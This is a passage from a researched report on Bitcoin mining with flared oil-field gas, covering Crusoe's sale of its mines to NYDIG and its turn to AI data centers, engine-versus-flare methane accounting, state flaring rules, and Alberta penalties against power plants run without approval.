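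The gas figure of 22 billion cubic feet also suggests that much of the fleet was not running at any one time. At 300 Mcf a day for every 1.25 MW, a 250 MW fleet would burn 60 million cubic feet a day and reach that total in a year. Even if Crusoe had burned all of it in the 29 months between buying Great American Mining and announcing the sale, which is more than it can have burned in that time, it would have averaged only 25 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 105 MW.

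Part of the difference could come from trailers that Crusoe added shortly before the sale, or from gas with a higher heat content than the calculation assumes. Some sites may also have used gas that nobody would have flared, which Crusoe would have left out of the total. But Crusoe described the 425 as units deployed "to date", which could include trailers it had since moved or retired.

Mining on flared gas was a small industry, and Crusoe made up a large part of it. Cambridge Judge Business School's rough estimate of the worldwide total was 507 MW in June 2024, about twice Crusoe's stated capacity.

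### Why Crusoe sold

Crusoe already earned most of its revenue from AI when it sold the mines. "It's become the majority of our revenue," Cavness said in a CNBC interview carried by NBC New York. Sacra's *Crusoe pivots to AI infrastructure* gives rough estimates for the private company, with AI cloud services growing from about 14% of revenue in 2023 to 45% in 2024 and mining falling from about 80% to 55%. Customers of the cloud service rented Crusoe's graphics chips over the internet to train and run AI models.

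AI attracted Crusoe because customers would pay so much for each megawatt. One megawatt powers 50 PH/s of fairly modern mining machines, which would have earned about $880,000 a year at the average hashprice of October 2025 and $470,000 at that of November 30, 2026. CNA's *AI infrastructure provider Crusoe valued at $30.9 billion in latest funding round* reports that Crusoe's contracts in September 2026 were worth more than $140 billion for over 6 GW of capacity, or about $23 million per megawatt over the life of the contracts. A miner would need 27 years to earn as much per megawatt at the October 2025 hashprice, and 50 years at the November 2026 one.

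This compares revenue, not profit. Crusoe's contracts presumably run for many years, and some include the use of expensive chips. Fred Thiel, who runs the mining company MARA, says AI data centers bring in far more revenue per megawatt than mining but also cost far more to build, CoinGeek reported in July 2026. CoinGeek adds that banks lend more readily to data center developers because the tenants are companies such as Google. A bank that lends to a miner has to rely on the price of bitcoin.

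Crusoe's own fundraising shows how investors responded.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Crusoe's business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $350 million | $1.75 billion | Mostly Bitcoin mining |
| December 2024 | $600 million | $2.8 billion | Mining and AI cloud |
| October 2025 | $1.375 billion | Over $10 billion | AI only |
| September 2026 | $3.9 billion | $30.9 billion | AI only |

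Pasricha reports in *Crusoe Energy Valued at $1.75 Billion For Clean Bitcoin Mining* that a fund that invests in sustainable energy led the 2022 round. By December 2024, the lead investor was Founders Fund, a technology investor, and Crusoe was raising money for its AI cloud, according to DBTA's *Crusoe Secures $600M in Series D Round*. Crusoe's valuation rose elevenfold in the next 21 months. The AI boom would have raised it anyway, so the sale of the mines explains little of the increase. But the money and engineers that Crusoe put into oil fields were unavailable for its AI business, which investors valued much more highly.

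Even if Crusoe had wanted to build its AI business on flared gas, there would not have been enough of it. Its campus in Abilene, Texas, is designed for 1.2 GW, almost five times the capacity of all the trailers it had deployed at oil fields. At the rate its modules used gas, the campus would need about 290,000 Mcf a day, or 60% of all the gas flared in the United States. The 6 GW that Crusoe has under contract is three times what all American flares could support.

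Crusoe sold at a good time, though well before the slump of 2026. Companies that were slower to leave mining have lost money on it. Core Scientific, once mainly a miner, spent $11 million more on mining than it earned from it in the second quarter of 2026. It also paid nearly $42 million to get out of a contract to buy new ASICs.

### What Crusoe kept

Crusoe kept looking for power first and then choosing a site to suit it. Lochmiller and Cavness present this as the link between the two businesses, and the joint announcement of the sale went further and claimed that the oil-field mines had "proved out a model" that much of the AI industry now follows. They had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Data Center Dynamics reported that Crusoe's cloud service began by renting space in other companies' data centers, including one in Iceland. Crusoe built its own data centers only later.

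Manufacturing is a more concrete connection. A company that puts hundreds of trailers at remote wells learns to build electrical equipment in a factory that is ready to run on arrival. The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Touts Contracted AI Infrastructure Capacity Nears 5 GW* (2026) reports that Crusoe makes electrical components with long delivery times at its own plants in Colorado, Oklahoma and Louisiana. It ships them to campuses whose tenants include Oracle and Microsoft, and plans a separate power supply for each campus.

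Crusoe also went back to building containers. In June 2025, three months after announcing the sale, Crusoe (2025) introduced Spark, a prefabricated AI data center that it said it could deliver in as little as three months. To show its experience, it cited "over 400 modular units already deployed globally", most of which were presumably the mining trailers it was handing over to NYDIG.

Spark has since become a larger part of Crusoe's plans. Serving an AI model to users takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small site can be enough. "You don't actually need an Abilene to do that," Lochmiller told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Crusoe is investing $200 million in a Spark factory in Brighton, near Denver, according to the City of Brighton, and Lochmiller expects a plant outside Denver to eventually produce up to a gigawatt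 of units a year. Spark units already run in Reno, Nevada, on solar panels and old electric-car batteries. Crusoe trucks the units to places with spare power, an approach it previously used to mine bitcoin with spare gas.

Crusoe's pipeline figures are far larger than the capacity it operates. In October 2025, Crusoe (2025) claimed a "power pipeline" of over 45 GW. In June 2026, it claimed a development pipeline of more than 40 GW, which included sites where it was still negotiating with tenants. By September 2026, it had over 6 GW under contract and 1 GW in operation. That 1 GW is about four times what it had deployed at oil fields in seven years.

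### The old fleet under NYDIG

By the time of the sale, NYDIG had more reason than Crusoe to own the mines. It was already a large miner, and the two companies had worked together for years on flare-gas projects and had hosted each other's machines. NYDIG also belongs to the same group as Stone Ridge Energy, a large American gas producer, so it could use the trailers at the group's own wells without negotiating with an outside seller. NYDIG said it wanted to use stranded gas throughout the life of a well, which would include more than the gas that is flared.

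The handover was under way by the summer of 2025. On July 7, Montana DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, received a request to transfer the air permit for the Altuve Pad from Crusoe to a subsidiary named NYDIG DFM. DFM stands for Digital Flare Mitigation, Crusoe's name for its method. The site is near the North Dakota border, and the permit allows up to ten gas engines there. By October, Crusoe was saying it had divested the mining business.

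NYDIG was still seeking permits for such sites in February 2026, when it applied to generate power and process data at a site called Hulk in Williams County, North Dakota, according to North Dakota DEQ's draft *Air Pollution Control Permit to Construct*. The application suggests that NYDIG was adding to or changing the fleet, though one site is weak evidence of whether the whole business was growing.

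NYDIG, too, has since turned towards other kinds of computing. In August 2026 it sold its bitcoin trading business to BitGo for $7 million in cash and about $35.5 million in stock, with up to $15 million more to follow, according to CryptoPotato's *BitGo Buys NYDIG's Institutional Trading Arm* (2026). NYDIG said it would concentrate on power generation, mining and data centers for high-performance computing, which includes AI. It claims to have more than 3 GW of projects in development and expects to be able to deliver more than 1 GW of that in 2027 and 2028. Its chief executive, Tejas Shah, called the data center business one of the most significant opportunities ahead. The wellhead mines' second owner, like Crusoe, therefore has a more lucrative use for its money.

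### Other companies at the wellhead

Crusoe had many competitors, including Giga Energy, EZ Blockchain and Upstream Data. In Colorado alone, at least half a dozen oil and gas operators had brought mining to their wells by the summer of 2022. Some competitors served wells much too small for Crusoe. Datahawk Energy, for example, worked with Renegade, whose first mine needed only about 11,000 cubic feet of gas a day.

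Larger companies have tried the method too. Data Center Dynamics reported that MARA had a flare-gas mine fully running, and that the oil company Hilcorp had announced a pilot mine on Alaska's North Slope, a huge oil region far from any gas market. HNO International set up a division to use flared gas for Bitcoin mining and high-performance computing. But MARA has also joined the move to AI, and Thiel's remarks about revenue per megawatt apply to MARA's own mines too.

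### Kazakhstan's plan for flare gas

In July 2026, just as American miners were losing interest in flare gas, Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a decree that provided for mining with it. A mining boom in 2021 had strained the country's aging power grid. The government then restricted miners to surplus power bought at auction, and many left the country or kept mining in secret, according to Adrian's *Flare-Gas*. The government now wants them back, and it also hopes to cut flaring and raise oil output, according to Euronews' *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field* (2026).

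Gizzat Baitursynov, a deputy minister for artificial intelligence and digital development, presented the details to the government on September 15. *В Казахстане намерены использовать попутный газ для майнинга криптовалют* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that a miner would make an agreement with an oil company and install its own power plant at the field. This would avoid adding load to the national grid, the government's main difficulty with miners in 2021. Baitursynov said the government was considering the same approach for methane from coal mines.

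Kazakhstan's flared gas could supply only a modest amount of power. The head of the country's blockchain and mining association estimates that all of it could generate 1.2 to 1.3 TWh a year, or a steady 140 MW or so. That is about half the generating capacity that NYDIG bought from Crusoe. The energy ministry counts up to 60 oil fields with gas to flare, so the average field would supply less than 2.5 MW.

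A separate Kazakh program for "strategic" mining is about twice as large. The government plans 300 MW in total, and the first 90 MW started up on September 12. Miners get power directly from approved power stations, so far only a coal-fired one, in return for contributing to a national bitcoin reserve. ПРАЙМ describes the contribution as 10% of the coins they mine, but CoinGeek, which discusses the rules in more detail, describes it as 10% of what remains after electricity costs. The second amount would be much smaller for a miner that spends most of its revenue on power.

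Miners at Kazakhstan's oil fields would have to pay for a power plant as well as their computers, and they now have less income to cover that cost. Hashprice, the expected revenue per unit of computing power, fell by about a third between the end of August and the end of November 2026.

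## Did burning the gas in engines cut emissions, as regulators were told?

Burning the gas in an engine probably did cut emissions at wells where the oil company would otherwise have flared it. The cut in warming over a century is between 15% and 46%, depending mostly on how badly the flare worked. Where the well would otherwise have closed, mining raised emissions because it kept the gas and oil flowing. In its claims to regulators, Crusoe assumed the gas would otherwise have been flared, which was not always true in Colorado.

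### A free way to flare less

When a regulator orders an oil company to stop flaring, the company may have to build a pipeline that never pays for itself or close the well. Miners offered a way to avoid both. Cavness told Colorado's oil and gas commission in June 2022 that mining was "a cost-free mechanism to reduce flaring," according to The Colorado Sun. Crusoe's presentation in New Mexico called it "a truly free solution".

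Crusoe also said that its engines had a higher destruction efficiency than flares, meaning that they burned a larger share of the methane. Cavness told the commission that the engines were designed to destroy 99.8% of the methane, against 93% for a flare. Hart Energy reported that Crusoe, using nearly the same figures, estimated that it cut greenhouse emissions by about 63%. By October, *Minimizing the Harm of Methane Emissions Through Flare Reduction* (Cavness and Chan, 2022) claimed a cut of up to 68.6%. The engines had hardly changed, but a new study had found that flares destroyed less methane than Crusoe had assumed.

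### How much methane a flare lets through

Governments and oil companies had long assumed that flares destroy 98% of methane, based on a small controlled study in the 1980s. Genevieve Plant and colleagues tested that figure from the air and published the results in *Science* in September 2022. According to *Fugitive Emissions from Flaring*, a summary from the team's own project, F3UEL, they made 12 research flights over the Permian, Eagle Ford and Bakken oil regions, where more than 80% of American flaring takes place.

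Lit flares destroyed 95.2% of their methane on average. But 3–5% of flares had gone out or never lit properly, and were releasing raw gas. The average across all flares, lit and unlit, was 91.1%.

Most flares performed close to the expected 98%, but a few, some as low as 60%, pulled the average down. An engine therefore cuts methane emissions substantially only when it replaces a bad flare. Crusoe's accounts used the 91.1% average for all its sites, which is fair if bad flares were as common there as elsewhere. But a company that brings in a miner may also maintain its flares better than most.

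### The comparison for one kilogram of methane

A kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide when it burns. If it escapes unburned, it causes about as much warming over a century as 30 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The table uses these two numbers for each kilogram of methane that reaches a flare or an engine.

| Equipment | Carbon dioxide from burning (kg) | Escaped methane, as carbon dioxide (kg) | Total (kg) |
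|---|---|---|---|
| Flare, 91.1% | 2.51 | 2.67 | 5.18 |
| Flare, 98% | 2.70 | 0.60 | 3.30 |
| Engine, 99.8% | 2.74 | 0.06 | 2.80 |
| Engine that leaks 3% | 2.67 | 0.90 | 3.57 |

An engine that burns 99.8% of the methane causes 46% less warming than a flare that burns 91.1%, and 15% less than a flare that burns 98%. An engine that leaks 3% of the methane causes 8% more warming than the 98% flare, but still less than the 91.1% flare.

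Nearly all the reduction in emissions comes from letting less methane escape, so an oil company could get most of it without any computers. Keeping flares lit and properly adjusted, so that they burned an average of 98% of the methane, would achieve about four-fifths of the reduction that the engine does.

Crusoe's 68.6% is higher than any figure here because Crusoe counted warming over 20 years. Methane does most of its damage early, and Chan (2022), in *Crusoe's GHG Footprint and the Case for Scope 4 Avoided Emissions*, used a factor of 82.5. With that factor, the 99.8% engine beats the 91.1% flare by 70%. (Crusoe's slightly lower figure probably allows for the heavier fuels in oil-field gas, which add carbon dioxide whether a flare or an engine burns them.)

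Methane's warming effect is commonly measured over either 20 or 100 years, and the choice greatly changes the result. Chan estimated that flaring the 1.7 billion cubic feet of gas that Crusoe used in 2021 would have released nearly 2,700 metric tons of methane, equivalent to over 220,000 tons of carbon dioxide over 20 years. Over 100 years, the same methane is equivalent to about 81,000 tons. If the flares had destroyed 98% of the methane, the 100-year figure would be about 18,000 tons, a twelfth of what Crusoe claimed.

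Chan added another 85,000 tons for the grid electricity that the computers would otherwise have used, which assumes that all of them would have run somewhere else. The assumption has some merit for Bitcoin, because new machines drive out some others. But the machines driven out belong to the miners with the most expensive power, which isn't necessarily the dirtiest.

### How much methane an engine lets through

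Chan describes a combustion efficiency of 99.91% as "regularly measured and confirmed" but gives no measurements. Whether that figure is plausible depends on the type of engine.

A rich-burn engine takes in roughly the amount of air needed to burn its fuel. A lean-burn engine takes in much more, which keeps the flame cooler and saves fuel but leaves more gas unburned. For four-stroke engines, the federal emission factors, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, are 0.045 kilograms of methane per million Btu for rich-burn and 0.522 for lean-burn. A million Btu of methane weighs about 19 kilograms, so a rich-burn engine emits about 0.24% of its fuel unburned and a lean-burn engine 2.75%.

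Cavness and Chan say that Crusoe uses rich-burn engines with stoichiometric combustion, meaning they take in just enough air to burn the gas. The 99.8% that Cavness gave the commission therefore agrees with the federal factor. A miner who bought lean-burn engines would have emitted more methane than a flare operating at 98% efficiency.

Field measurements show the gap between the two engine types. *Methane Exhaust Measurements at Gathering Compressor Stations in the United States* reports tests of engine exhaust at 67 stations in 11 states. The 63 lean-burn engines emitted an average of 5.62 kilograms of methane an hour, and the 39 rich-burn engines 0.40. The federal factors seem to come from this study, since both differ from the government's older factors by the same percentages, so the study is not independent support for them.

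A smaller study, *Methane Emissions from Natural Gas Compression Operations*, is less reassuring. It covered 24 facilities in the Permian and Bakken but found only six rich-burn engines. Together they leaked about ten times as much methane as the emission factor the government was then proposing, though without the outliers they roughly matched it. If that factor was close to the final one, the engines leaked about 2.4% of their methane, slightly more than a flare that destroys 98%. Six engines are too few to establish an average, but they suggest that a few bad engines can greatly raise a fleet's emissions, as a few bad flares do.

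The same researchers also measured gas that slips past the pistons and leaves through the crankcase vent, which an exhaust test misses. This gas made up 11% of emissions from the gas-fired units, while unburned gas in lean-burn exhaust made up 76%. If a rich-burn engine's crankcase leaks as much, the leak could be about 0.4% of the fuel, more than escapes through the exhaust.

All these engines drove compressors. A mine's generator may run differently, because the gas supply varies and the operator switches machines on and off. Manufacturers' figures don't show how much methane such a generator emits in use, since nobody can reproduce test-stand conditions in the field, according to PTAC's *Methane Emissions in Stationary Engine Exhaust and Best Management Practices for Mitigation* (2023), a report on a Canadian testing project. The project planned 110 field tests to measure how much methane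 engines leak in use, but it also chose engines that drive compressors.

Methane can also escape when the engines stop. Hart Energy reported that Crusoe's systems were available 97.7% of the time. If the other 2.3% of the gas went to a flare that destroys 91.1% of its methane, about 0.2% of the total methane would escape from the flare. An engine that destroys 99.8% of its methane releases about the same amount in normal running. Together they would release about 0.4%, still far less than an average flare.

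### What Earthworks filmed near Walden

The environmental group Earthworks made one of the few independent checks on a miner's generators. Andrew Klooster, its Colorado field advocate, took an infrared camera to D90's Oxbow well pad on June 18 and July 26, 2022. On both visits, gas was still being flared beside the Crusoe units. In July, the camera showed unburned gas billowing from four of the six combustors, which Klooster called "some of the worst, most inefficient combustion I've seen in the state". He filed complaints with the oil and gas commission and the state's air regulator.

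The camera picked up only a wisp of emissions from two Crusoe generators. "They do appear to be more effective," Klooster said. Cavness and Chan quoted that remark in Crusoe's defense two months later, but left out his complaint that flaring was continuing "even with the Crusoe units operating".

This kind of camera shows a plume but doesn't measure it. Based on federal emission factors, a rich-burn engine burning 300 Mcf of gas a day would emit about half a kilogram of methane an hour, and a lean-burn engine about 6.5 kilograms. A wisp fits the smaller amount better, but it is weak evidence for the 99.8% figure.

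The combustors mattered more to the site's total. If an engine takes all of a well's gas, emissions fall by 46%, but if it takes half and a flare burns the rest at 91.1% efficiency, they fall by only 23%. Cavness's comparison to the commission applies only to gas that enters the engine, so a regulator estimating a site's emissions also needs to know how much gas goes elsewhere.

### When the alternative is a closed well

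"Crusoe only operates where there's an obvious counterfactual: without Crusoe, gas would be flared," Cavness and Chan wrote. At some wells, the gas clearly would have been flared otherwise. Montana Board of Oil and Gas' *Gas Flaring* (2025) records that in June 2025 Montana let the oil company Petro-Hunt keep flaring 116 Mcf a day for another year at a well more than 25 miles from a pipeline. Getting the gas to market would have cost about $3.2 million, which would have taken 38 years to recover from sales at $2 per Mcf. Petro-Hunt had asked Crusoe about using the gas, but the well produced less than half of what Crusoe needed.

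Colorado, by contrast, adopted a flaring ban in November 2020, partly with places like Jackson County in mind, where companies had flared three-quarters of the gas they produced in the first ten months of 2019, according to The Colorado Sun (2020). From January 15, 2022, the ban also covered companies that already had permission to flare. COGCC's *Rule 903.d* (2022), the oil and gas commission's guidance on cryptocurrency mining, lists the remaining exceptions, such as up to 24 hours during an equipment upset and up to 60 days for testing a well. Otherwise, a company without a pipeline had to use the gas, get a variance (a temporary exemption) from the commission, or close the well.

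If the well would have closed without mining, its gas would have stayed underground, at least for the time being, instead of being flared. In that case, every kilogram that goes through the engine adds 2.80 kilograms of warming emissions. Usually nobody can be sure whether the well would have closed. Counting only emissions from the gas, mining lowers expected emissions if the chance of closure is below 46% where the flare would have worked at 91.1% efficiency, or below 15% where it would have worked at 98%.

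Including emissions from the oil makes the test much stricter. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 430 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Mustang B11, the well in the Hobe Minerals lawsuit, produced enough oil in a month before it closed to release about 2,560 tons. Running the well's gas through an engine that burns 99.8% of it, instead of a flare that burns 91.1%, would cut emissions by about 460 tons. Mining at such a well would therefore lower expected emissions only if the chance that the well would otherwise have closed were below about 13%. This assumes that no other producer would have replaced the missing oil. If others had replaced all of it, the limit would go back up to 46%.

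Hobe said that well had already closed when the miner arrived. Ingve's mine likewise kept a threatened well producing. Micah Parkin, executive director of the campaign group 350 Colorado, objected to mining at wells for this reason, saying it "encourages continued fossil fuel extraction".

Variances make the answer less clear, because the commission didn't always enforce the ban at once, as at D90. Williford Resources applied for a variance the day before the January 2022 deadline, and the commission, called ECMC since 2023, let it continue burning gas at some wells and venting it unburned at others for another year (ECMC, 2023). Williford failed to present a required plan for complying by August 2022. The company was still seeking a flaring variance in what appears to be an April 2026 hearing list published by the Sierra Club. A miner at a well like Williford's might have replaced years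 of flaring, or of venting, which is far worse.

Mining can also lead to new wells, as XCL's president said of its deal with Crusoe in Utah. Cavness and Chan wrote that Crusoe had a strict policy against encouraging "new drilling for natural gas production", but associated gas comes from wells that companies drill for oil. Hart Energy reported that Crusoe expected the XCL project to use 6 million cubic feet of gas a day and cut emissions by up to 273,000 tons a year. The estimate holds only if XCL would have produced and flared all that gas without the deal.

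### "Sold" and "captured"

State records can show less flaring without showing whether emissions fell. In its mining guidance, Colorado told oil companies to report gas that generates electricity for a mine as "Sold", even at a price of zero. The records for a well that reopened with a mine would therefore show gas sales and no flaring.

New Mexico reached a similar result in a stranger way. Oil companies had asked the state to accept mining as a "beneficial use" of gas they would otherwise waste. The New Mexico Oil Conservation Division refused in its *Notice of Rule Interpretation* (2022), on the grounds that mining was a separate business from producing oil and gas. But the notice still let companies count the gas as "captured" if it first passed through a sales meter, whatever happened to it afterwards.

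### North Dakota's tax credit

North Dakota went further and gave oil companies a tax credit for using the gas. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2328* (2021) set the credit at 75 cents per million Btu, up to $6,000 a month per well, for at most 12 months. "Conversion to computational power" was one of the uses it listed. A single 300 Mcf module would burn enough gas to reach the monthly limit.

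Cavness had presented the case for the bill to legislators that March. Crusoe's slides said that the credit would help pay for pipes, valves and earthworks, since many oil companies could not justify "even modest" spending without a quick return. So the service had a small cost, though a year later, in Colorado, Cavness would describe it as cost-free.

The law included a check that the gas was stranded. If a well had a pipeline or a contract with a pipeline company, both companies had to certify that the pipeline was full or that a connection was unfeasible. But the credit depended on how much gas the equipment used, and the law required no methane measurements or evidence that the well would have produced without the equipment. Based on the figures in the table, the state paid about $17 for each ton of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided if the flares were 91.1% efficient, and about $80 if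 they were 98% efficient.

The credit expired on June 30, 2023, but North Dakota has other rules that favor generators. Under the North Dakota Century Code, a company may flare a new well's gas for a year. After that, its options include capping the well, connecting it to a pipeline, or installing a generator that uses at least 75% of the gas. The code's *Temporary exemption for oil and gas wells* also exempts gas from the state's gas tax for two years and 30 days if it powers a generator at the well. This exemption used to require the generator to use at least 75% of the well's gas, but the 2026 text has no minimum, so a company can now claim it for the gas its generator uses while flaring most of the rest.

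## What happened when mines at gas wells ran without permission?

Crusoe took its emissions figures to regulators in person, so they knew its mines existed, but regulators usually learned of unauthorized mines from neighbors who heard them. The fullest record is from Alberta, in western Canada, where miners and their power suppliers ran at least five gas-fired power plants without approval between 2020 and 2022. Noise complaints led officials to three of the five. The plants ran for three and a half to fourteen months, and the penalties were small compared with what a mine could earn.

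### Alberta's exemption for small power plants

Anyone who wants to run a power plant in Alberta needs approval from the Alberta Utilities Commission (AUC), the province's regulator of electricity and gas utilities. Until April 2022, a company could skip the application if its plant met all five of the conditions listed in the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Link Global Technologies Inc* (2022):

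- The plant's capacity was below 10 MW.
- The company generated electricity solely for its own use.
- The plant did not directly and adversely affect anyone.
- It kept within the province's noise limits.
- It did not harm the environment.

Companies judged for themselves whether they qualified. Because they didn't have to apply, it was hard to tell which ones had judged wrongly.

The size limit was generous for a mine at a gas well, but several miners failed the own-use condition. The AUC held that the same company had to generate and use the electricity. A plant failed the test if one company owned the engines and another owned the computers, even if both were on the same site and no power line led away from it.

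A separate exemption covered plants below 1 MW. Above that size, a gas-fired plant generally also needed approval from the province's environment department.

### Link Global at Greystone Manor

Link Global Technologies, a Vancouver company, started a 5 MW plant in Sturgeon County on August 27, 2020. Its four generators burned gas from wells run by MAGA Energy and powered mining machines owned by Block One. A small surplus of gas flowed into a pipeline, so the gas was not entirely stranded.

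The nearest home was about 510 meters from the plant, and the first row of houses in the community of Greystone Manor about 685 meters. Residents complained repeatedly that autumn, and the AUC's enforcement staff opened an investigation, according to the St. Albert Gazette's *Hearing delayed for company facing fine related to Sturgeon County bitcoin mining*. Link Global's own acoustics consultant found that the plant had exceeded the night-time noise limit at one home on four nights, by at most 1.7 decibels.

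That excess is small. More seriously, the investigation found that Link Global had no approval and had started the plant without consulting the residents or the county, assessing the noise, or checking the effects on the environment.

On March 19, 2021, the AUC ordered Link Global to shut the plant every night from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The gas supplier, MAGA, could not keep its gas flowing properly with the generators off, so it had to close its own plant at night too. Link Global switched off the generators in stages and finished on March 25. Meanwhile, a resident reported that the plant was still running at night, and the AUC sent inspectors to watch the shutdown. The AUC accepted the delay, but ruled that Link Global had breached the order by waiting until April 8 to confirm in writing that it had complied.

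Hay bales later brought the noise within the limit. The AUC still ordered the plant to close in August 2021, partly because residents had never had a chance to raise their concerns in an approval process. The AUC had also refused to let a Greystone Manor landowner take part in the enforcement case, because it was not considering the merits of the project.

Link Global also argued that it had met the own-use condition. Block One's two founders owned about 10% of Link Global and sat on its board, so the companies were partners in practice. The AUC replied that the law exempted a person or a corporation, not a partnership. On March 8, 2021, four days before enforcement staff filed their case, Link Global bought Block One's machines. The AUC accepted that the company met the condition from that day, although nothing at the site had changed except who owned the computers. (It later reopened the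 question, then dropped it when the exemption itself was abolished.)

### The plant nobody complained about

Link Global had started another plant, a 3.5 MW site near Kirkwall, two months before the one in Sturgeon County. It used the same type of generator and also had no approval. The area was thinly populated, with the nearest home about 2 kilometers away, and nobody complained. The original investigation did not cover the plant. It was added to the case only because Link Global and the enforcement staff agreed to include it in a partial settlement in May 2021.

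The two plants differed mainly in how close people lived to them. Sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance from its source doubles, so the Sturgeon plant would have been about 12 decibels quieter at 2 kilometers than at 510 meters, even without absorption by the air and ground. It had exceeded the limit by less than 2 decibels, so it would probably have complied easily at Kirkwall.

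The AUC thought the Kirkwall plant did little harm. Its generators were rated to emit 0.675 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, slightly above the limit of 0.6, and normally ran below full power, which lowered their emissions. But Link Global had neither an environmental approval nor confirmation that it didn't need one, so the AUC ordered the plant to close too.

Kirkwall had run without approval for 426 days and Sturgeon for 364, according to CoinDesk's *Link Global Faces $7.1M Fine From Alberta Utilities Regulator* (2021). By then, Link Global had filed paperwork to restart Kirkwall and had moved the Sturgeon plant, whose portable units could be used at another site.

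### A third plant at Westlock

On March 10, 2021, two days before enforcement staff filed the Sturgeon case, Link Global started another plant, in Westlock County. The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Green Block Mining Corp* (2022), which uses the company's later name, describes six generators of 1.475 MW each. Their combined capacity of 8.85 MW was more than that of Sturgeon and Kirkwall together, but below the 10 MW limit. The company had not assessed the noise or obtained an environmental approval.

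In the May settlement, Link Global agreed that it had been "unaware" of the rules when it started its first two plants. At the time of the settlement, its Westlock plant had been running for ten weeks, but the settlement did not include it. Westlock kept running after the AUC ordered the others to close in August. In October, enforcement staff wrote to the company about additional power plants. Link Global shut Westlock on November 30, after the staff had asked the AUC to order its closure. The AUC did not explain in its decision how the staff learned of the plant.

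Enforcement staff accused the company of concealing its actions. The AUC later let staff drop this as a separate charge and raise it instead when the penalty was decided. Its 2022 decision therefore found only that Westlock had operated illegally, which the company admitted.

### How C$7.1 million became C$346,500

In October 2021, CoinDesk reported that Link Global could face a C$7.1 million penalty over its Sturgeon and Kirkwall plants. The two sides had already agreed on a fine of no more than C$75,000 for the main violations there, so nearly all of the C$7.1 million must have been the company's gains from mining.

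The AUC needed audited accounts to calculate those gains. Green Block told the AUC in the summer of 2022 that the audit was nearly finished, but it was still unfinished in March 2024.

By then, the two sides had settled. Under the December 2023 agreement, Green Block had to pay C$346,500, less than 5% of the amount first sought, plus up to C$60,000 of the enforcement staff's legal costs. It also agreed never to operate in Alberta again, according to Rocky Mountain Outlook's *BC company fined 400k for unregulated Sturgeon County power plant*.

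Green Block had trouble paying even that amount. It paid C$140,000, received a 30-day extension, paid another C$20,000 and asked for seven more months. The AUC refused in its *Decision on Application for Review and Variance of Decision 26379-D05-2023* (2024), more than three years after the first complaints from Greystone Manor. At that point, C$186,500 of the penalty was still unpaid.

### Avex Energy

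Avex Energy ran a 3.55 MW plant in the County of Stettler without approval from April 23 to December 22, 2021, according to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Settlement Agreement with Avex Energy Inc* (2024). Avex's customers were bitcoin miners (CTV News, *Alberta Utilities Commission fines another unlicenced power generator mining bitcoin*). People could hear the plant from almost 3 kilometers away, and nearby residents complained. Enforcement staff began investigating in December, and Avex shut the plant that month at their request.

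Avex had to pay C$241,477, but only C$10,496 was a fine, and the other C$230,981 was part of what it had earned by selling the electricity. The fine was 30% lower because Avex had admitted the violation and cooperated, and the repayment was also reduced. Avex could pay in monthly installments over three years.

### Energy Sustain Services and the one-megawatt limit

Energy Sustain Services also broke the law, though it took more care than Link Global. It bought gas from Response Energy's well in Brazeau County. The well had stood idle since June 2017, when the local pipeline system closed permanently. From February 15, 2022, Energy Sustain Services burned the gas in a rented 1.475 MW generator. Some of the power ran a compressor that helped lift oil from the well, and the rest ran 87 mining machines owned by Zong Tang, the company's sole director and shareholder.

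The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Allegations against Energy Sustain Service Ltd. and Zong Tang, Phase 1* (2023) describes what the two companies did before starting. Response Energy consulted the county and residents within 500 meters, and notified those within 1,500 meters. The companies also estimated the noise and put up straw bales to reduce it. They concluded that they didn't need the Commission's approval.

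On March 8, residents about 400 meters away complained to the AUC of constant noise from the generator and cooling fans. They had known about the generator and the well, but not about the mining. Measured noise exceeded the limit on one night at a closer home, about 200 meters away. After Response Energy rearranged the bales, the noise stayed within the limit. The AUC did not find that the companies had broken the noise rules.

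For more than four months after the complaint, enforcement staff thought that Response Energy ran the power plant. They first learned of Energy Sustain's involvement on July 20, seven weeks after the plant shut down at their request.

The plant failed the own-use test because Energy Sustain generated the power but Response Energy and Tang used it. It also failed the 1 MW test, which Energy Sustain had misunderstood. The AUC counts the generator's rated capacity, regardless of how much power it produces. The 87 computers would have needed only about 260 kilowatts, assuming each used about 3 kilowatts, which is typical of modern machines.

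Around October 2022, Energy Sustain replaced the generator with a quieter 503-kilowatt one, small enough not to need AUC approval. Medicine Hat News (2024) reported that the company later settled for a C$10,000 fine. Its good intentions were not a legal defense, because it had misunderstood the law rather than the facts.

The AUC later tightened its rules. Since April 25, 2022, owners of new plants between 1 and 10 MW have had to file an application even if they use all the power themselves, though a short checklist is enough if the plant meets certain criteria. Plants below 1 MW remain exempt. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Crusoe's modules, a 1 MW generator burns about 240 Mcf of gas a day, so a miner at a small well can still start up without applying to the AUC.

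### The 96 MW mine that asked first

Mojek Resources proposed a power plant far too large for either exemption. It applied to install 18 gas turbines, with output capped at 96 MW, inside an existing oil facility in northwestern Alberta (Alberta Utilities Commission, *Gage Bitcoin Mine Power Plant*, 2023). The turbines would have powered 64 containers of mining machines.

The AUC refused in March 2023, partly because Mojek had not consulted the neighbors properly. The rules required Mojek to speak individually with everyone affected within 800 meters and keep records. Its consultant had spoken informally with a few landowners and written nothing down. Nobody from the company had spoken to a resident 660 meters away about the planned 24-to-32-foot-high noise wall.

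Mojek also gave conflicting accounts of who would own the mine. Its application named Mojek as the owner, but at the hearing its consultant said that another company would own the machines, and Mojek confirmed this. Unless that company owned or rented the site, Alberta's electricity law required the mine to buy its power from the grid, which would have defeated the purpose of the project.

The review also revealed that the applicant, Mojek, owed the local municipality taxes equal to 5% of the municipality's revenue and had paid nothing since 2018. Alberta's oil and gas regulator had taken over Mojek's assets after a long series of violations.

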